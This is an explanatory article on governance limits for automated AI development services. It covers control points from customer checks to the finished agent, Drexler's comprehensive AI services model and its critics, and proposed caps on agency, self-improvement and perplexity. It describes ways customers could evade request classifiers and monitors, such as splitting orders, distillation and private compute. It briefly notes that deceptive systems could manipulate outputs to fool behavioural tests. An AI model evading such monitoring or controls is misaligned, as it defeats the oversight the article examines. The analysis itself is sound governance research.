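# Governance limits on what automated AI development systems may be asked to build

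## Automated AI development services and the points where a limit could apply

An automated AI development service consists of one or more AI systems that design, train, test or improve other AI systems on request. The companies that make the most capable AI built such systems for their own use first, and AI now writes most of their code. Outside customers get much of the same ability, because the AI they rent for software and research can also help make more AI. A provider is a company that runs an AI system and gives others access to it.

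A development limit is any rule or mechanism that restricts what people may ask an automated AI development service to build. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed or tried several kinds, including checks on customers, licences, controls on computing power and AI systems that refuse certain orders. The worry is that a single customer could order a powerful, broadly capable agent that nobody else has agreed to or inspected. Critics raised a version of this worry about Eric Drexler's 2019 model of comprehensive AI services, in which general capability comes from many bounded services, including services that build new ones, rather than from one agent. They objected that somebody would order the agent anyway.

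### How developers build an AI system

Nearly all automated AI development systems are built around a language model, a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to work out what text should come next. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text in a huge body of writing, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. The average error, called the loss, falls during this process. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. Developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

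Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can work this out before training starts, which makes training compute convenient for setting thresholds in rules.

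A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. According to Kaplan, models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits many recent gains in coding and mathematics to a form of reinforcement learning in which a program, rather than a person, checks each answer. Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

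The model itself only takes in and produces text, and ordinary software around it makes it an agent. That software supplies a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a machine on which to run code. When the model's output names a tool, the software runs the tool and feeds the result back, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. The model's parameters usually stay fixed from one task to the next, so it keeps a memory by writing notes to files and reading them back later. None of this takes further training, so a developer can make a capable model much more independent by changing only the software around it.

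### How much of this work AI already does

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorts its researchers' use of coding agents into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the results. Use of agents rose in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The figure had reached 5.7 by November, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report for Apollo Research, which studies the risk of AI escaping human control.

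These ratios are easy to over-interpret. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) treats the first as three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI was counting how long the agents ran, and an agent can run for hours without achieving anything. Success rates are more informative. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports a 46% success rate on delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. On tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successes that OpenAI recorded in the six months to its September report.

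Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's shared codebase. They also give a more informative figure, the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that it does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. They divide the research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Agents now do most of the work, including filtering pretraining text and supplying the reward signal in post-training. Agents also do nearly all of the reviewing, since people review less than 0.01% of what the agents do. People still set the broad direction and decide whether a large training run goes ahead.

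The fullest outside assessment of how much AI speeds up AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The uncertainty is large. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. METR takes no payment for such work, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check whether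 AI caused the acceleration.

If the doubling is real, researchers must have more than doubled their speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of methods, so the two growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If the total doubles from two to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, a threefold increase. Cotra allows for two- to threefold. Better methods come from labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labour. Researchers would then need to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra's guess for the present is nearer ten, because the easy ideas are found first. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

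Salvaggio is sceptical that such gains carry over to research as a whole, and cites a study from the summer of 2026. Its researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and asked the human authors to grade the attempts. The agents could engineer an experiment, but they were poor at choosing hypotheses and kept going when an approach had plainly failed. This fits OpenAI's finding that agents do little high-level planning. These weaknesses are less reassuring about development on request, because a customer with a clear idea of what to build supplies some of the direction that the agents lack.

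### Bounded services and general agents

A bounded service does one stated kind of job, and a person sets its inputs, resources and stopping point beforehand. Pistillo and colleagues mention an agent that optimises kernels, the low-level code that runs on AI chips. It receives code, tries changes, measures the speed and returns the fastest version. It can determine very little beyond how efficiently a model runs.

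A general agent is a single AI system that pursues open-ended goals across many domains with little human direction. For example, a general agent given a bank account and told to run a business would choose the products, write to suppliers, hire contractors, deal with the tax office and keep the business running indefinitely.

A bounded service and a general agent could use the same language model. They differ in breadth, duration and the permissions that the surrounding software grants, all of which are matters of degree. Pistillo and colleagues contrast the kernel optimiser with the "automated AI researcher" that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028, which could shape both the training and the testing of its own successor. That researcher would work in only one field, so it would not be a general agent as defined here, but it would have far more discretion than the optimiser. Combining services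 blurs the distinction further, because a small program that passes work between bounded bookkeeping, purchasing and advertising services toward one goal may behave much like a general agent.

### One order, from customer to finished system

Imagine that a customer goes to an automated AI development service and types: build me an agent that runs any business.

The customer's identity is the first point at which somebody could stop an order, because the provider opens an account before the service reads the request. The provider can ask for documents, turn some applicants away and sort the rest into access tiers, each with its own permissions and conditions. A government could require a licence at the same point. Identity checks are a fair way to detect known criminals and their fronts, but they are much less useful for predicting what a respectable firm will order later.

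The next point where a limit could apply is the request. The provider may have trained its model to refuse orders of this kind, or may have added a classifier, a separate program that flags restricted requests or answers. The service can refuse a flagged request or use a fallback, which passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic's block on requests to build frontier models (those at or near the highest capability reached so far) in Claude Fable 5 is a limit of this kind. The imaginary order is easy to catch as worded, but harder to catch if it is split over several weeks into separate requests for an invoicing assistant, a program that shares out tasks among assistants, and a place to store their notes.

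If the order gets through, the service can fill it in three ways. It can wrap an existing model in new software, post-train an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter), or pretrain a new model from scratch. Computing power is the third point where a limit could stop the order, and how much it matters depends almost entirely on which method the service uses. Pretraining a frontier model takes so many chips that their makers and the companies that rent them out are bound to notice. Post-training can take far fewer chips, and wrapping needs only enough computing power to run the agent.

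Chips are also easy to reassign. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical hacking ability. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction reduced chip use on Astra but hardly changed total chip use in these experiments.

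The fourth stopping point is the development work itself. To train a business-running agent, the service might write hundreds of simulated companies, with ledgers, late deliveries and suppliers who haggle, let the model run each one many times, and reinforce whatever behavior made money. This work leaves logs that a person or another AI system can read. The reader can tell that an innocent-sounding order was not innocent when the simulated companies span twenty industries and the training rewards the model for never asking its owner anything. But a few of the same simulations would be good training for an accounting assistant. And if the customer runs the training on rented or private machines and uses the service only for pieces of code, the provider sees only those pieces.

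The last point where a limit could apply is the finished agent. Someone could test it before handover, register it, or cap the money it may spend without a signature. If the provider keeps the agent on its own computers, it can monitor the agent and switch it off. It loses both powers if it gives the customer the weights, and nobody can recall the weights once the customer publishes them. Even if the provider keeps the weights, a customer with enough of the agent's outputs can try distillation, which means training another model to imitate them.

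### Four questions for any development limit

Limits differ in whom they bind. A provider's own policy binds only that provider's customers, and a customer whose order for a business agent is refused can take it to a competitor the same day. A statute binds every company in one country. A control on chips affects people in any country who need a great many chips, but not those who need only a few. The party that a limit binds may also differ from the party that carries out the forbidden work. A rule on cloud companies, for example, requires those companies to check what their customers are doing but does not bind the developer.

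Every limit needs a criterion that a person or program can use to recognise forbidden work. Training compute is measurable, but it is a poor guide to what a model is for. "General agent" is closer to what people fear, but no instrument measures it. Whoever drafts a limit has to choose between a criterion that is easy to check and one that matches the concern, or find a way to combine them.

As the imaginary order showed, a customer could evade a limit by splitting the request, misdescribing it, borrowing another firm's account, starting from an open-weight model, or moving the work to private machines. Evading one limit may require only rewording a sentence, while evading another may require buying a data centre, hiring engineers and waiting two years. A limit that is this hard to evade may be worth having even though a determined customer can defeat it.

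Screening can burden legitimate users, because forbidden orders are presumably rare and even an accurate classifier may flag many more harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of a million orders are forbidden, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would stop 95 forbidden orders and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The firms behind the harmless orders would get a refusal, a weaker model or a wait for human review. Identity checks and log-reading would also require firms to show a supplier their identity documents and perhaps their trade secrets. Safety researchers could be particularly affected, because some of them study dangerous agents by building small ones.

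## Drexler's 2019 services model and the objection that someone will order an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that AI could come to exceed human ability at every task without anyone building a general agent. A large collection of bounded services would do the work instead, a model he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He described AI development as something a customer could order, though no company could supply much of it until several years later.

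Drexler accepted that AI might speed up AI research without obvious limit, but denied that this would require a self-modifying agent. He was arguing against earlier accounts of self-improving machines. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers, above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagined the machine as a single agent that improves itself, gains enormous power and pursues its own goals.

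### Research without a self-modifying agent

The argument is that advances in AI let people automate more and more human tasks, and the parts of AI research that people still do themselves are human tasks too. Further advances will therefore let people automate those parts, a few at a time and in the end perhaps all of them.

Drexler's examples of such tasks include devising training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Building applications also involves tasks such as consulting the customer, making prototypes, testing and monitoring. The tasks are loosely connected, and none requires competence at everything. For example, a service that designs chips doesn't need to be able to interview customers. The evidence in 2019 was modest. Researchers had used automated search to find better network designs and training rules, but people still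 had to define what the search should cover.

In Drexler's model, research services produce algorithms and components, and development services combine these into finished systems. Some of these systems are better research and development services, which are used in the next round. Improvement is therefore recursive, but no system rewrites itself. Drexler thought this was also better engineering than self-modification, because developers can pool the experience of thousands of copies, train an improved version centrally and test it before release.

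In Drexler's model, the services could build a general agent but do not need one to work. Drexler also thought a general agent would be a poor product, because customers want a car driven or a spacecraft designed, and they care about quality, reliability and cost. Comprehensive services would by definition cover everything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could usefully do. Drexler concluded that the incentives to build a risky self-modifying agent were "remarkably small".

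Drexler's account of research has held up well, since AI now does most of the hands-on work, split into many separate jobs, and each model helps build the next. He expected thorough automation, which some early readers missed. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) assumed that human researchers would still have to turn the services' insights into new systems, and that automating every part of AI research would be nobody's first choice.

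### Control of research and bounds on tasks

Drexler divides AI development into basic research and applications. Basic research yields algorithms and tools, which do not act on the world directly, so it can run very fast with few people involved. Drexler distinguishes three roles for people in this research. They participate when they carry out a step themselves, which may slow the work. They guide when they set objectives and judge results. They monitor when they watch the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of what the research produces, ready to intervene. Guidance and monitoring can take place outside the research loop, so they need not slow the research.

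Drexler's discussion doesn't go far enough for anyone designing a development limit. He excludes the kinds of misbehavior to watch for and the interventions they would call for. He also excludes the development of applications, which covers an order for an agent that can run any business.

Drexler's passages on bounded tasks are more useful. He argues that designing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, because it requires only the allotted machines and time and gives the designer no reason to act on the wider world. The same holds for designing the designer. He adds that pressure for speed and economy tightens these bounds by removing abilities a service does not need, which would leave its components no spare time to plan for anything beyond their task.

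Developers can also limit a system from outside, even if they cannot interpret its internal workings. They can withhold information, erase its memory between jobs, keep it small, or restrict which other services it may call. They can also monitor those calls. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would be expected to call services for preparing and delivering food, but a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins might trigger a warning. A provider could monitor development orders in the same way. If a project described as a bookkeeping assistant keeps calling services for hiring, negotiation and advertising, the provider has reason to ask what the customer is building.

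These bounds work when the customer wants them. A customer who wants an open-ended agent will specify an open-ended task, and optimisation will then make the system better at that task. Drexler acknowledges that bad actors could use strongly optimised AI for "open-ended exploitation of internet access for wealth maximization". Withholding information has also become harder since 2019, because today's services start from language models that already contain some information about nearly every field.

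### Safeguards against customers who order one anyway

The report discusses the problem of customers ordering dangerous agents several times, though critics sometimes say the model overlooked it. Drexler states that comprehensive services would include building dangerous agents and would make them easier to build. Since many people want to realise the dream of AGI, he thinks somebody will probably do so "unless actively prevented". He also writes that agents told to maximise money present "particularly difficult problems". He treats all of this as a risk from bad actors and calls for the study of new policy options, but does not choose one.

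The report does propose safeguards, and each depends on a particular party being in control of the services.

Drexler's mildest proposal is a set of voluntary guidelines describing existing good practice, such as building for a stated task, testing before release and assembling systems from separate parts. He wanted them to place little burden on researchers. They would help developers who already intend to be careful, but they would not stop a customer who has decided to build an agent, because that customer can ignore them.

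Drexler also proposes predictive models of human approval. Developers would train these models on law, news, fiction and other writing to predict which actions people would object to, then use the predictions to flag or block plans. The proposal preceded the classifiers and trained refusals that providers now use for similar purposes. The safeguard works only if whoever runs the service keeps the approval model switched on, so it fails if a customer runs the service privately and removes the model.

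Another safeguard is to have AI systems check one another. Some propose designs, others compete to find flaws, and the operator arranges their roles so that they have little opportunity to collude. This depends on the operator wanting criticism. A customer who controls all the systems can leave out the critics, or instruct them to look for technical faults and ignore danger.

The distribution of capability among organisations might also help. Drexler notes that concentrating it would make central control easier, while dividing complementary abilities among several organisations would make them depend on one another and let each see some of the others' work. If no single firm could supply all the parts of a general agent, several firms would have to accept a customer's order. But somebody would have to impose that division, and Drexler expected research capacity to be widely distributed, with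 the leading companies gaining an advantage from integrated systems and private tools.

The most ambitious proposal is a system of AI security services. AI systems would first play attackers and defenders in simulations biased in the attackers' favour. The defenders' successful methods would then go into use, with ample resources, before dangerous agents appeared. After that, surveillance would set an upper limit on the physical capabilities of any untrustworthy party, and the security services would act on threats. Drexler hoped this would let people live safely alongside powerful agents that do not share their values.

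This requires far more control than the other safeguards. Some government or coalition would need a large advantage in resources, the authority to watch everyone else, and enough of a head start to prepare without opposition. Drexler openly sets the political questions aside. The plan also deals mainly with agents that somebody has already built, so it is more a substitute for a limit on development than an example of one.

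### Cheaper agents and private gains

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, introduced many readers to the model with a 2019 summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. Shah described the core idea as looking at the path by which people will develop general intelligence, instead of assuming that a superintelligent agent will appear at some point. In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that if somebody found a single, very powerful learning algorithm before comprehensive services existed, the services would not yet have captured the economic benefits, and somebody would build an agent to get them. Drexler's claim that incentives to build agents would be weak therefore depends on the services arriving first.

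In the blog post *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, called the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. Ngo agrees that AI services will surpass people in many ways before any single system does so across the board. But he expects the services to converge on something like a single goal-directed agent more than Drexler does. If so, the model might describe the early stage of AI development correctly but be a poor guide to the stage at which AI becomes truly dangerous.

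Alexander's objection is that an agent would be more effective. Suppose a company wants more paperclips. A system built with 2019 technology would study how people had made paperclips before and give a plan to a manager, who might then make them 10% more effectively. An agent that could invent new methods and carry them out would do better, so there would eventually be pressure to build one. Alexander added that Drexler disagreed, for reasons Alexander did not understand. The review also raises the possibility that an agent could emerge without anyone ordering it. Developers who train a system in simulated worlds to give it common sense might find that it had also acquired agent-like drives.

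Drexler's own account of what the services can do makes these replies much stronger. A general agent needs planning, memory, specialists for each kind of work, and a way to coordinate them. Comprehensive services would supply all of these, including the coordination, which Drexler lists as a service with a seamless interface to the rest. Every improvement in the services makes the agent cheaper to assemble. The buyer also keeps the profits, while much of any harm falls on other people.

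Simple algebra shows where the two sides differ. Let *Vₐ* be what the agent would earn its buyer in a year and *Vₛ* what the same buyer could earn with ordinary services. Let *T* be the number of years of use, *C* the cost of assembling the agent, and *P* the penalty the buyer expects from the law or from the agent's failures. The buyer gains by ordering the agent if

*T* × (*Vₐ* − *Vₛ*) > *C* + *P*.

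Drexler argues that better services raise *Vₛ*, which shrinks the agent's advantage. The critics argue that better services also reduce *C*. Both effects are real, and the outcome depends on their relative size. Suppose ordinary services earn a trading firm $900,000 a year, while an agent would earn $1 million but cost $5 million to assemble. The firm would need fifty years to recover its money. If better services then raise ordinary earnings to $950,000 and reduce the cost of assembly to $20,000, the agent's advantage halves, but the firm recovers its money in under five months. This calculation includes harm to outsiders only if a law or a court adds it to *P*.

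Agents have a larger advantage than usual for some goals. One reader of Drexler's later work argued that services can do everything the productive economy needs, but that an individual who just wants more money would still place enormous value on an agent that earns it unsupervised. Such goals are also easy to specify. *Drexler on AI Risk*, a review posted on LessWrong, gives maximising a portfolio's value as an example of a goal that is simpler to specify than a military one. The reviewer still considers military AI especially risky, because workable substitutes for the real goals probably exist and the incentive to get ahead of competitors is strong.

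### Drexler's answers in 2019 and 2023

The 2019 report contains a partial answer to Alexander. Drexler argues that an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. People will hand over control in tactical work where speed matters, such as missile defence and financial trading. Strategic decisions have higher stakes but seldom require such speed, and even a hurried leader has time to pick from a short list. Drexler expected senior decision makers to keep their authority because they would gain little by giving it up.

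This argument is persuasive about heads of government and large companies, but much less so about a customer who orders an agent to run a small business, because choosing from lists of options all day is the chore the agent would remove. Drexler also concedes that AI would control some activities, including trading, which is an obvious use for an agent told to make money. People in the AI industry review almost none of what research agents do, which suggests that people readily give up detailed supervision when there is too much to supervise.

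Drexler also argued in the report that agents would be harder to build. A developer would have to combine the whole range of services, and the machinery for improving them, in one autonomous system, and he saw no benefit in the extra work.

Revisiting the report in 2023, after GPT-4's release, Drexler acknowledged that language models had weakened that argument. Drexler had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but one general model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler thought this significantly, though not decisively, undercut the claim about complexity, and that general agents might be more directly accessible than the report had suggested. Drexler now considered their development likely, even though services had reduced the agents' value.

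Drexler kept the rest of the model. Companies still adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, so generality can make specialisation easier. Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer than equally capable arrangements of task-focused ones, and attributed the appeal of unitary agents to habit, anthropomorphism and bragging rights. Drexler now favoured an "open agency", an organisation of separate AI systems in which some propose plans, others criticise them and people can see which system did what. Drexler expected most of the danger to come from people who were irresponsible, malicious or hungry for power.

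That last expectation makes the security proposals more important, but the 2023 update omits the sections on security services, the spread of research capacity and guidelines, as outside its focus or too broad to summarise. The update therefore gives a more pessimistic estimate of how easily somebody could build an agent, without a revised account of who would prevent it or deal with the result.

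A later forum comment, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, draws the natural conclusion that anyone who has well-behaved AGI could probably build a misbehaving agent trivially with the same methods, whether or not the AGI was made of tools. A tool AI is one that people use for a task and that does not pursue goals of its own. The commenter does not count this against research on tools, because the danger arises with every approach. That is fair to Drexler as a safety researcher, but the customer still has an easy way to get an agent. Wrapping a capable model in goal-setting software takes less work than anything Drexler described in 2019.

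### Unnecessary, unwanted or preventable

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that general agents are unnecessary, that few people will want them, and that those who do can be stopped. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

The claim that agents are unnecessary is about technology and economics. The AI companies' experience supports it for research, since they have automated most of the hands-on work without handing it to one self-modifying system. It remains an open question whether bounded services can do everything else as well as agents. Alexander doubted that they could for problems with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. He also wondered whether systems that decide for themselves what to investigate would eventually outperform those that do not.

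Drexler's claim that bounded services can do the important work of general agents does not depend on a development limit. If the claim is true, a society that can get its medicines and spacecraft from such services gives up little by forbidding general agents, apart from the burden on customers whom the limit stops by mistake. If agents turn out to be much better at important work, society will lose large benefits every year the prohibition lasts, and the pressure to repeal it will grow. Drexler's economic argument is therefore more useful to supporters of a development limit than to people who think the market will make one unnecessary.

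The claim that few people will want an agent is a prediction about demand, and it too could be correct without any limit on what the systems may be asked to build. But when there are many customers, even a small share ordering agents is too many. Suppose a million customers each place one order a year, and each order has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being for a dangerous agent. That makes an average of ten such orders a year. If the orders are independent, the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 22,000.

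Low demand makes a smaller share of the screening flags correct. If ten orders in a million were forbidden instead of 100, about one in a thousand flags from the hypothetical classifier above would be correct, instead of one in a hundred. Reviewers who see a thousand false alarms for each real one are likely to become careless.

The claim that determined customers can be stopped is the only one that depends on a development limit or a defence that works after the agent exists. In the same example, a limit that stops nine orders in ten still lets through an average of one a year, which means a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. A limit that stops 99 in 100 reduces that chance to just under 10%. Whether either limit is good enough depends on how much damage one agent can do, which depends on the defences.

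The claim holds only if somebody controls every service good enough to build the agent. But Drexler expected many groups to have access to advanced development tools, so a customer refused by one provider could go to another. Cooperation among providers would help, particularly when a customer buys the planner from one and the memory from another, because neither provider alone would see the whole order.

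The parties in control must also be willing to apply the limit to themselves. This is awkward because the companies that run the best services and the governments that regulate them have the most money and the strongest competitive reasons to build agents. A military may order an agent with its government's approval. Such a buyer does not fit well into Drexler's category of bad actors, and a limit that binds only outside customers would not cover it.

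In Drexler's preferred sequence, people first have very capable services, then use them to prepare defences, and only later face a dangerous agent. The 2023 update implies a shorter interval between the services and the agent. A development limit could lengthen it again, and would need to block orders for dangerous agents only until the defences worked. But somebody would have to build the defences in that time, and a government that treated the limit as a complete solution might not do so.

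Enforcing the limit also requires a way to identify forbidden orders. Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warned that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behavior. A rule against building general agents would leave providers to decide how much planning, memory and independence is too much. People who propose numerical caps on agency want to choose those thresholds in advance.

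## Proposals to cap how agentic or capable a new system may be

A rule that forbids a kind of AI system has to define it, preferably so that a provider can check whether a requested system fits the definition before building it. Two Harvard researchers want to measure how agentic a system is. A US nonprofit is trying to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the systems that develop AI. OpenAI's leaders want companies to cap how capable a model may be, and suggest measuring capability by how well the model predicts text.

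These definitions can be compared by applying them to the same three imaginary products. A coding assistant takes a bug report, edits the program, runs the tests and stops when they pass. A company-running agent has a bank account, a mailbox and an instruction to increase profit, and runs until someone turns it off. The third product joins separate services for choosing products, buying stock, advertising, hiring and bookkeeping, each of which answers one question and stops. Every morning, a program of about fifty lines reads the bank balance and passes each service's answer to the next.

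### A ceiling on agency

Most tests of AI agents record whether the agent finished a task, so a high score may reflect intelligence, agency or both. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) want to measure agency separately, so that a regulator could permit a very intelligent system with little agency. They divide agency into three parts. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding from one task to the next. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking a person. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal by trying new approaches when earlier ones fail. Boddy and Joseph chose these three because they recur in the literature on agency, and don't claim the list is complete.

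Researchers would take the measurements inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. To make a probe for persistence, they would collect activations from multi-step scenarios and adjust the weights until the total was high when the system persisted and low when it gave up.

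The method can also change a system's behavior. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer and *v* is a pattern of numbers associated with persistence, the operator replaces *h* with

*h* + *αv*.

A positive *α* should make the system more persistent and a negative one less so. Boddy and Joseph would scale *α* so that a value of 1 moves the probe's reading by one standard deviation on a standard set of scenarios. The operator would choose a target between −1 and 1 on an "agency slider", and a controller would adjust *α* until the reading matched the target.

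There is some reason to expect this to work. In 2024 another team used probes to find what a chatbot had inferred about its user's age, gender, education and social status, and could alter the inference in the same way. But persistence, unlike a simple fact such as a user's age, is a pattern of behavior that may extend over days. Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and say their approach still needs testing on different kinds of agents.

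With a working measure of how agentic a system is, regulators could require tests before release, and insurers could charge more to cover more agentic systems. Limits could also vary by use. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might have little independence and flexible preferences but high persistence, for reliability. They also propose a hard ceiling to prevent harm to society as a whole, above which nobody could continue developing or deploying a system. They compare the ceiling to emission standards and limits on nuclear material, but do not specify a number for it.

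A single ceiling would also need a rule for combining the three scores, which the paper doesn't provide. A system that scores 0.9 for independence, 0.9 for persistence and −0.6 for rigidity averages 0.4, as does one that scores 0.4 on all three. But the first is much more likely to continue a job after its owner stops paying attention.

The coding assistant could easily exceed a ceiling intended for the company-running agent. A good assistant fixing a difficult bug makes sensible assumptions, works for hours and tries something else when a repair fails. The company-running agent differs mainly in breadth, which none of the three parts of the definition measures.

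Probes would probably miss the joined services. Each service stops after one answer, so its readings would be low. The persistence comes from the fifty-line program, which is ordinary code and has no activations to read. Boddy and Joseph's definition still fits the whole arrangement, since it works unsupervised and can look for another supplier when one fails. A tester could detect this by blocking a supplier and watching whether the arrangement looked for another. But this test relies on outward behavior, which Boddy and Joseph wanted to avoid because a deceptive system can manipulate its outputs more easily than its activations. The customer would also have to submit the finished arrangement for testing.

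### Routine development and recursive self-improvement

A regulator more worried about runaway progress than about independent agents might define forbidden work by its effect on AI development. Krystal Jackson, who directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which configurations of AI systems call for stronger safeguards. The institute is preparing guidance with developers and researchers. According to its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, people broadly agree that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but have not agreed on its form.

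The distinction is hard to draw because any company that uses AI to write its training code already has AI improving AI. According to the forum post *recursive self improvement is three different things*, people use "recursive self-improvement" for processes that differ in speed, in how easily outsiders can observe them and in what governments could do about them. In one of these processes, already visible in coding agents, the software around a model improves while the model itself stays the same, so a rule about training would not cover it.

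One way to make the distinction precise is to ask how the rate of improvement changes as capability grows. Let *C* be capability on some agreed scale, and suppose that it grows at the rate

*dC/dt* = *kCᵖ*.

If *p* is 1, capability grows by a constant percentage each year. If *p* is greater than 1, the percentage keeps rising, and the formula reaches infinity in a finite time. With *C* starting at 1, *k* at 0.5 a year and *p* at 1.5, it reaches infinity in four years. No real system could do this, because chips and electricity would run out, but a value of *p* above 1 would be a warning that improvement had become strongly self-reinforcing.

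An auditor could estimate *p* from a company's records, but not very accurately. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, and *p* depends on how such a figure changes over time, which is even harder to measure. A provider could not calculate *p* for a single order. So this test might suit a regulator who supervises a large AI company, but it would not help a provider decide what to build for a customer.

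Of the three products, the coding assistant is the most likely to fall under a rule against recursive self-improvement, because AI companies use such assistants in their own research. Whether its work is routine depends on who uses it, what they use it for, and how much of the process people still control. These are facts about the configuration, so Jackson's question about configurations is more useful here than a list of forbidden products.

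An agent that runs a furniture company does not improve any AI system, so a rule of this kind would not cover it, however independent it was. For the same reason, the rule would not cover the joined services, unless the fifty-line program also found the service with the worst results each month and ordered a better one from an automated AI development service. The arrangement would then be improving itself, although none of its parts would be. A careful owner might well add this step, because replacing the weakest part is an obvious way to increase profit.

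### The perplexity proposal

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a test text has four tokens, and before seeing each one the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Multiplying these gives 0.04, the probability the model assigned to the whole text. Perplexity is one divided by that probability, reduced to an average per token by taking the fourth root:

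(1 / 0.04)^(1/4) ≈ 2.24.

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 would have a perplexity of about 1.78, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. Developers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss that falls during pretraining. The loss is about 0.80 for the first model and 0.58 for the better one.

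*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree on common capability limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is having a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text, and that other training methods mostly put that intelligence to use.

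Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what they will be. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a loss of 0.904, a perplexity of nearly 2.5.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argue in *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 30 November 2026) for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but would require proof of adequate safeguards before a company passed each limit. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would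 happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity also has no obvious human equivalent, so a loss of 0.70 does not correspond to a known multiple of human ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A company could therefore check whether a model had crossed a perplexity limit without knowing whether it had crossed the limit that Altman and Brockman care about.

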